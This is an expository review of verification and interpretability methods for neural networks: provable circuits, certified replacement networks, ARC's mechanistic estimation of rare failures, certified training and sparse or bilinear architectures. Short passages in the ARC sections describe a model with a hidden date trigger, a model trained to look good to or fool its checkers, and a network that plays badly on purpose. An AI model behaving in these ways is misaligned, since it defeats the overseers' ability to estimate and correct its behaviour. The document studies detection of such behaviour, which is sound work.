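This explanation was also incomplete at first. It implied that the model's scores should shrink towards zero when k(a − b) is close to π, but a simpler formula without this shrinkage fitted the scores better. The researchers found that most neurons carry a weaker second signal at twice the frequency, which compensates for this shrinkage.

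### Circuits that provably agree with the whole network

Turning an explanation into a verifier took specialist work for each of these tasks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, automates the process by letting a standard verifier check whether a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network. For every input z in some continuous region, the requirement is

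‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

Everything outside the circuit stays at a constant value, such as zero. To check this, the researchers pair two copies of the network, as fairness verifiers do, but one copy runs only the circuit and both receive identical inputs.

Because the choice of constant is arbitrary, a second requirement lets the rest of the network vary. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the components outside it take the values they have when the full network runs on another input z from the region. The circuit passes if, for every z in the region, its output stays within δ of the full network's output on x.

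To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components one by one, deleting a component only if the verifier proves that the rest still meets the requirement. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the regions, a circuit that meets both requirements still meets them after components are added. Deleting components one at a time is then certain to end with a subset-minimal circuit, unlike with the six-node XOR network.

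Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder, but the researchers can often get close. They look for blocking sets, which are small groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, the smallest selection that includes a component from each is 2 and 4, so every valid circuit has at least two components. In their experiments, they searched for blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits matched the resulting minimum size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

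They compared their method with the usual one, which deletes a component if the outputs stay close on sampled inputs. The table gives the results for the first requirement, with 100 circuits for each combination of dataset and method. The components are neurons for the digits and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect patterns in small patches of an image.

| Images | Size, sampling | Share robust, sampling | Size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
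|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All verified circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm never deletes a component without a proof. In the experiment, this robustness required only about one to three extra components on average. The sampling method takes less than a second, but most of its circuits do not stay close to the network throughout the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits from standard methods met the second requirement.

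The regions are small neighbourhoods of particular images, similar to those in the verification competition. The method also works only on networks small enough for the verifiers to handle.

### Readable stand-ins for language models

To explain a large language model, researchers often train a more readable network, called a replacement network, to imitate part of it. A sparse autoencoder converts the numbers in the residual stream at one layer into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the original numbers from those features. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same form but imitates a block of neurons. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

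These labels describe the replacement, so an auditor can use them to learn about the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, examines whether this holds when someone rewords a sentence.

They chose a word with several meanings in each test sentence and paraphrased the sentence at three levels, from the mildest, replacing one earlier word with a synonym, to the strongest, having a language model rephrase the sentence. At each layer, they recorded the model's activations at the chosen word for all paraphrases and computed the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

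The table shows the overlap, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
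| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, about 11 of the 20 features remain when a word is replaced with a synonym, and fewer than 5 remain when the text is rephrased. In the worst layer, about 2 remain after rephrasing.

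These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary rewording, because most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. In one example, the sentence asks how "someone" could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the paraphrase says "somebody". Four of the eight strongest features for "culture" in Gemma 2 2B concern biology, and all four disappear at a point the researchers found by searching for one that suppresses them. They don't show that writing "somebody" is enough to reach that point.

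A replacement that always showed the same harmless features would score perfectly on overlap without being trustworthy, so Ladner and Althoff also certify how closely the replacement imitates the model. Their verifier analyses the two side by side and finds a limit δ on how much any output number can differ anywhere in the box. A separate search for points where the two differ greatly shows how large the difference can actually get. Each combination of sentence and layer takes a little over a minute on a laptop.

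In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the largest possible difference for a typical sentence was between about 0.06 and 0.23 with one synonym, and between 0.19 and 1.9 with full rephrasing. The certified limits were larger in later layers of all the models. The differences found by searching also grew, so the verifier's approximations can't fully explain the increase.

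Training replacement networks with verification in mind can improve them. Ladner and Althoff trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This lowered the certified limit by about 90%. It also made the autoencoder easier to interpret, with an average of 14 active features instead of 74, but slightly worse at reconstructing the original sentences.

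The remaining limit was still large, with a median of about 50 for boxes whose median radius was only 0.7. The training doesn't always lower the limit. For boxes with a radius of 0.01, it raised the median from 11 to 30.

Even after this training, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the top 20. The verifier calculates the range of values each feature can take in the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value.

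Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If swapping a synonym changes a model's computation, an accurate account of that computation should change too. An auditor who relies on these features would then need a more stable model as well as a better replacement network.

The certificates also don't combine into a guarantee for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from the activations of paraphrases they had run, and nobody has proved that other paraphrases stay inside the boxes. They propose to close this gap by proving, for each layer, that every point in its box leads to a point inside the next layer's box. The present boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. They also point out that even a perfectly faithful replacement may lack a feature for something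 dangerous the model represents.

### The largest model and the hardest property

The largest model with a certified explanation in these studies is Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters. The certificate bounds the error of a replacement network at one layer, for activations within a box around those of one sentence and its paraphrases. It does not cover the model's answers.

The hardest property researchers have proved using an explanation is accuracy over every possible input. They have proved it for one-layer transformers that find the largest of four numbers and for networks with one hidden layer that compose permutations. Both kinds of network are small enough to check by brute force, and both tasks have an exact answer for every input.

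## Estimates derived from structure in place of proofs

A proof has to allow for the worst way a network's small errors could combine, even when they almost certainly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving up proof but still deducing conclusions from the network's weights. ARC has described this as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. The result is an estimate that may be wrong and should change if someone finds structure in the network that it did not account for.

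### The presumption of independence

The basic assumption comes from *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. If we know the probabilities of two events and have no reason to think they are connected, we multiply the probabilities to estimate how often both happen. If someone points out a connection, we revise the estimate.

Mathematicians reason like this about prime numbers. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime as independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so we expect infinitely many pairs like 11 and 13, although nobody has proved it. The same argument wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and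 3 are the only such pair. Michael Winer of ARC accepts that arguments of this kind can fail, but claims that when one does, a more sophisticated argument explains the failure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the idea to rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. An auditor would need roughly 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one, but about 3 million are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately.

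Three million inputs, a million for each condition, give only a rough estimate, because a million inputs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a given condition. Using 100 times as many inputs, still only 300 million, reduces the typical error in the product of the three probabilities to about 17%. The presumption of independence is a much bigger risk. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. ARC therefore wants the evidence for independence to come from an understanding of the model, the detector and the inputs.

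### Rare outputs of small language models

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in a sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write documents that convince the model the year is 2032. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in uncertain details, such as the president's name, at random, and only a tiny share of the documents would have to be convincing.

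Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried several estimators on transformers with one to four layers. They drew each input token independently and picked output tokens that the model ranked first with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

Their best method based on internals split the activations in the last hidden layer into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. For example, if the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times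 as common, that input counts for a thousandth as much.

Hilton admits that the line between the two kinds of method is blurry. The importance sampling used gradients, which depend on the weights, and the method based on internals analyzed only the last layer. Still, importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, and cryptography can make such inputs infeasible to find. ARC moved on to simpler networks, where it could work out the theory first.

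### Matching random sampling

ARC's current goal is to do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that this is always possible. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that selects the question. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than the list of weights. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation, such that:

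- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is "mechanistic".

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. The context prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, which it could do if there were only one question.

ARC's researchers have since stated the idea in simpler and stronger forms. In Winer's 2026 version, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on random instances of any architecture, at any level of precision. In their 2026 paper on wide random networks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any other procedure if it is also given a record of how training selected the weights. If so, we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

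The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks have little structure to understand. Suppose an output depends on 10 bits of the input in no particular pattern. There are 1,024 cases, and an estimator with time to check 512 of them can't do much better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains over sampling for trained networks, which have more structure.

A mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no values as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. We try 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. Without a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere, a mechanistic estimator would keep 0 for the unchecked inputs and return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. Winer applies the same rule to the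 parts of a network, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs doesn't count as evidence about other inputs. The rule is far stricter than an opinion poll would need, because training may have shaped a model to look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

ARC acknowledges it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A ban on random sampling comes close to one but is too strict, because an estimator may choose inputs at random as long as it doesn't generalise from them. By Winer's rule, even the estimate for the three conditions isn't mechanistic, since it measures each condition by sampling. ARC's researchers think they agree on enough cases for the term to guide their work. That isn't enough for a certifier, who would need a test that a developer could dispute and an outsider could repeat.

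### Cumulant propagation, one layer at a time

Cumulant propagation calculates how the distribution of a network's activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. Take two neurons whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

- u = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)
- v = ReLU(5x₁)

The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also Gaussian, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and therefore a standard deviation of 5. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives u a mean of 5/√(2π), about 1.99, and a variance of 25/2 − 25/(2π), about 8.52. v has the same mean and variance as u.

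The neurons share x₁, so they tend to rise together. Before ReLU, their covariance is 3·5 + 4·0 = 15. To find it after ReLU, the method replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials called a Hermite expansion, whose first few terms give the best fit of their degree under the bell curve. This turns the covariance into a series too:

Cov(u, v) = 15/4 + 15²/(100π) + … ≈ 3.75 + 0.72 + 0.02 + …

The exact value is about 4.49, so two terms already come close.

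A neuron in the next layer computes w = ReLU(u − v). The difference u − v has mean 0 and variance 8.52 + 8.52 − 2·4.49 = 8.06. If it were Gaussian, the mean of w would be √8.06/√(2π), or 1.13. The true mean is 0.89. The Gaussian fits badly because u − v is exactly zero whenever neurons u and v are both off, which happens for 35% of inputs.

Cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. For a quantity d with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[d⁴] − 3·(E[d²])². Including the fourth cumulant of u − v lowers the estimate from 1.13 to 1.03, which removes about 40% of the error.

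Two neurons are a hard case, but in a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated contributions, so the sum is close to Gaussian and a few cumulants describe it well. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, passes them through each layer's weights and activation function, and returns the estimated means at the output.

The method must still keep some high-order terms. In a random network of width n, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat powers of a single neuron's activation separately and, when K is odd, track one extra number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

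### Results for wide random networks

The main theorem in the May 2026 paper states that the algorithm G satisfies

E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])²] = O(ε²)

for each output, in time O(n/ε²). The O means "up to a constant factor". Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each to reach the same accuracy, so the saving is a factor of n, the width. The theorem assumes that:

- the number of layers is fixed while the width grows without limit
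- the activation functions are polynomials
- the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 2/n
- the inputs follow a standard Gaussian
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

The researchers tested ReLU networks of width 256 and found the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, and some reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic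 estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often run slower than sampling because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise the code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. They compared the algorithm with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much computation. Sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and the algorithm still beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

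Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to lower it. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so the network may not learn to avoid it, but an estimate could include the disaster's probability from the start. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

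These estimates are still weak for deep networks, even when the weights are random. In June 2026 ARC opened a contest for better algorithms because its own algorithms "break down as the depth grows". The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32.

### A bound on the average network

The theorem bounds the error on average over random draws of the weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, since otherwise those networks alone would push the average over ε². But a certifier has one network, whose weights come from training, not a random draw. The algorithm could be badly wrong about that network without contradicting the theorem. An auditor's bound from random tests is weaker for rare failures, but it holds for any network.

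The theorem doesn't give a numerical error bound for width 256 either, because it doesn't specify the constant factor, so running the algorithm on a particular network gives an estimate with no known margin of error.

Training can easily produce structure that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose neurons A and B are each +1 or −1 at random, and C is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. A later neuron that fires when A·B·C = 1 will always fire, but an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and predict that it fires half the time. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order 19 would be wrong in the same way about 20 neurons if 19 were random and the last were their product.

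These limits matter less for common measures of social bias, such as a gap in hiring rates, because an auditor can usually estimate such measures well enough from records. Estimates from the weights would help more with bias that severely affects very few people.

### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The missing inductive step is a procedure that updates the explanation π each time training changes the weights, so that the estimator can track the right high-order cumulants.

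One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights would be a typical draw. ARC doesn't expect this to work exactly as stated. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, acknowledges in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that it can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

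ARC wants to build the explanation during training because the finished weights alone may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code except what it does. If a network were scrambled this way, studying its weights would be no better than testing it. ARC hopes that building the explanation during training takes no more compute than the training itself, which would at most roughly double the total.

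An outside certifier that receives only the weights might therefore have to rely on an explanation the developer recorded. If that explanation is bad, ARC's estimate can be wrong, because the estimator doesn't have to check it, whereas a compact proof would still be valid. ARC argues that this is acceptable when an honest algorithm writes the explanation during training, because the accuracy guarantee then covers the whole process. Making the explanations checkable would multiply the time needed by the number of weights, which ARC considers impractical.

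Real inputs raise a different problem, since no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs from samples but to analyse the model itself mechanistically. Suppose a model fails when its input x exceeds 3, and x is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us. The true failure rate is 0.135%, and 100 samples have an 87% chance of containing no failure. But the same samples determine the mean to within about 0.1, and from this we can calculate a failure rate between roughly 0.10% and 0.19%. The calculation depends on x being Gaussian, and we don't know what distribution to assume for text.

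Winer justifies the different treatment by arguing that training has optimised the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, but nothing has optimised nature this way. The argument is weaker when the inputs come from other AI systems or from people who want to break the system.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

ARC has also hoped to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an input on which the model's output looks good but comes from a different mechanism than the one that explained its good results in training. If no applicant in the two-neuron hiring network's training data had a qualification above 0.99, the explanation of the network's performance would involve only h1. A detector would then flag the first applicant who activated h2, before anyone noticed that the score was unfair.

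Separating dangerous anomalies from harmless novelty would be harder, because a network may handle an unusual application with neurons it rarely uses and still treat the applicant fairly. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all.

### Criticisms and ARC's replies

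David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes obstacles to the plan in a sequence of posts that ARC announced on its own site. His main worry is facts that a model simply picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and no analysis of its weights can explain why. Some facts like this have to be taken as given in an explanation. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be taken as given, the explanation is useless for safety. An overly ambitious search for explanations fails as well. It might use all its compute deriving the law of gravity from falling apples and the orbit of the moon, although the model never made the connection.

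ARC now answers by separating the two sources of surprise. Facts about the world can come from data, but everything the network computes from them needs an explanation. This rule is clearer than what ARC had before, although ARC has hardly begun to test it. Winer writes that in a few months the treatment of real data went from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a list of technical questions it hasn't yet worked on.

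It is also unclear whether anyone can find the explanations. Christiano thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, as phenomena in mathematics and physics seem to, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. One reader called this a bet on P = NP, roughly the claim that every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. Christiano replied that the two are not really related. ARC's version does require less, because its algorithm can watch the training and doesn't have to search for an explanation from scratch.

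Other readers asked what the estimator should estimate. One argued that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and their circumstances, so we cannot determine from the weights whether following an instruction literally was helpful or negligent. An estimate needs a specification just as a proof does. Christiano replies that ARC is working first on quantities with precise definitions. For properties that we can describe only as the hidden cause of what we observe, he has ideas, but they are "far from a complete story". Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

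A further objection is that a model could learn to fool the estimator, as models now learn to recognise tests. Christiano replies that an estimate from the weights, unlike a test, could be used to penalise a model that behaves well in training but would behave differently later. But no one can try this on a deceptive model until the method works on trained networks.

Even a successful explanation would not be readable. It might be as large as the network, and a program would use it to answer numerical questions. When asked about a chess network that sometimes chooses to play badly, Christiano said the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games but would never report that the network wasn't trying. A certifier would therefore have to trust the program that produced the number, without an account of the mechanism to check it against.

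Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

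## Networks built so that guarantees are easier to give

Proving something about an existing network is difficult. A developer can instead choose an architecture or training method that makes the proof easier, though this usually lowers accuracy or takes more computing power.

### Scores that never fall when a qualification rises

In the two-neuron hiring network, an applicant in group 1 who improves from x = 0.99 to x = 1 sees their score drop from 0.99 to 0.5. A developer can rule out such drops by allowing only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. The proof takes two lines:

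1. If no input to a layer falls, no weighted sum in the layer falls, because the weights are non-negative, so none of the layer's outputs fall either.
2. Raising a qualification lowers no input to the first layer, so applying step 1 to each layer in turn shows that the score doesn't fall.

This holds for every applicant and any number of layers, and a certifier only has to check the signs of the weights. The biases can have any sign. So can the first-layer weights on inputs other than the qualification, because those inputs stay the same while the qualification rises.

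The guarantee does not ensure equal treatment. The network score = ReLU(x − 0.5a) satisfies the guarantee but lowers the score by half a point for everyone in group 1 with x of at least 0.5.

The constraint also limits what the network can learn. If every activation function is a ReLU, the score can only rise at a constant or increasing rate as the qualification rises. It can't, for example, rise with experience up to ten years and then stay flat. Adding neurons that compute min(z, 0) solves this, because min(x, 10) = 10 + min(x − 10, 0), and min(z, 0) never decreases as z rises. But if more of a qualification makes someone worse at the job, a network with this constraint still can't learn that.

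### Limits on how fast a score can change

A function f has a Lipschitz limit of L if, for every two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. This resembles the definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues, with distance as the measure of how different two people are. The hiring network's limit is at least 49, because above x = 0.99 the scores in group 1 fall by 49 points for each point of qualification.

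ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only the weights in a ReLU network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Each layer's weights have a largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, and the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of these factors. If the developer keeps each factor at 1 or below, two outputs are never further apart than the inputs that produced them.

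Suppose the developer also multiplies the group a by 0.01 before passing it to the network. The two members of a matched pair are then only 0.01 apart, so the limit guarantees, without a verifier, that their scores differ by at most 0.01. The limit also protects decisions that aren't close, again without a verifier. If the cutoff is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 will still be accepted after any change to the inputs smaller than 0.12.

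A network built this way can't make sharp distinctions, even legitimate ones. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors can also greatly overstate the network's true limit. Suppose one layer turns (p, q) into (2p, q/2), and the next halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer can double a distance, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every point where it was, so the true limit is 1. Capping every layer at 1 rules out harmless combinations like this one, so the network may fit the data less well than one where only the true limit is held to 1.

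### Training on the bound itself

Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region around each training example and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow, whereas ordinary training reduces only the errors on the examples themselves. Since the bounds are formulas in the weights, gradient descent can reduce this worst-case error like any other loss.

In the hiring network, h2 has output weight w and lies between 0 and 0.01, so the gap within a matched pair is at most 0.01·|w|. Adding this bound to the training loss would push w from −50 towards zero, and at w = −1 the developer could prove that the gap never exceeds 0.01. The penalty that Ladner and Althoff used to tighten their autoencoder's certificates works similarly. In both cases, the guarantee comes from calculating the bound for the trained network, and training with the penalty only makes a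 useful bound more likely.

Certified training can substantially reduce accuracy on images. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 pictures of everyday objects. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the network classified about 53% of unaltered pictures correctly and they could certify about 35%. With a limit of 2/255, the figures were about 80% and 63%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly, but without a certificate.

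### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Other designs aim to make a network's mechanisms easy for people to find and read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained with almost all weights equal to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

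The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers, one that detects any opening quotation mark and one whose sign shows whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

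Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than its agreement with the model on the inputs used to find it.

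The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. The researchers also couldn't scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of work.

The method ensures by construction only that the model has few connections. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives this as the method's main advantage, because it rules out the many small stray connections between features that ordinary models can have. Having few connections doesn't guarantee that a circuit extracted from the model is faithful.

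*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that they could misrepresent the model. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit for the absurd task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

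In another test, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori used only sentences with one man and one woman to search for circuits. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits apparently followed the rule "choose the opposite of the second person's gender", which works only when the two people differ in gender. An auditor who studied such a circuit would draw the wrong conclusion about how the model handles gender.

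Drori blames the method of extracting circuits, not sparse training. He set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values, and thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter on his post recommends testing a circuit by deleting random or adversarially chosen sets of the other nodes, so that the result doesn't depend on their effects cancelling out.

To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction. The results are preliminary, but the researchers suggest using this approach on narrow, important behaviours such as deception or refusal, because that would take much less computation than explaining a whole model.

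### Successors in 2026

Later work has made the parts of such models easier to study but hasn't solved the problem of scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block but lets only the 8 most active affect the output. They measured interpretability by having another language model describe each neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for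 an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons.

For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. The median was 12 neurons. But deleting the 11-neuron circuit examined in detail still left the word with 20% of its original probability, so other neurons can partly replace it.

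Because the model's true neurons are known, it can also be used to test the replacement networks that researchers use to explain ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues compared the output direction of each true neuron with the closest direction that a replacement network found. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Both were given the correct numbers of total and active neurons, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

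Barez and colleagues still list scaling as the main difficulty for weight-sparse training. Fine-tuning an existing language model so that each attention head attends to only a few words takes less compute, they report. The model's performance stays close to the original, and its circuits have fewer parts. They also warn that other parts of a model can undo the effect of a local constraint. In an earlier design that suppressed all but the strongest neurons, features remained mixed together in the weak ones, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again.

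### Layers that reduce to a table of coefficients

A bilinear layer has no ReLUs that switch on and off. It multiplies two weighted sums instead:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, with coefficients that can be calculated from the weights.

Suppose a bilinear layer gives an applicant with qualification x and group a the score q₁x² + q₂xa + q₃a². The scores of equally qualified applicants from groups 1 and 0 then differ by q₂x + q₃. For x between 0 and 1, the largest gap is the larger of |q₃| and |q₂ + q₃|, so an auditor can calculate the exact worst case from two coefficients without dividing the inputs into cases.

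With hundreds of inputs there are too many products to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore rewrite an output exactly as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and λᵢ is the strength and sign of its effect. If only a few λᵢ are large, a few patterns explain most of the output. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, discarding all but a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%.

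They also tried a puzzle in which a network labels digits by their similarity to a secret image. The network's strongest pattern was that image, which they recovered from the weights alone. Other researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to solve the puzzle for an ordinary network.

Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers matched those with the usual layers when given the same training time, and did slightly worse when given the same amount of data.

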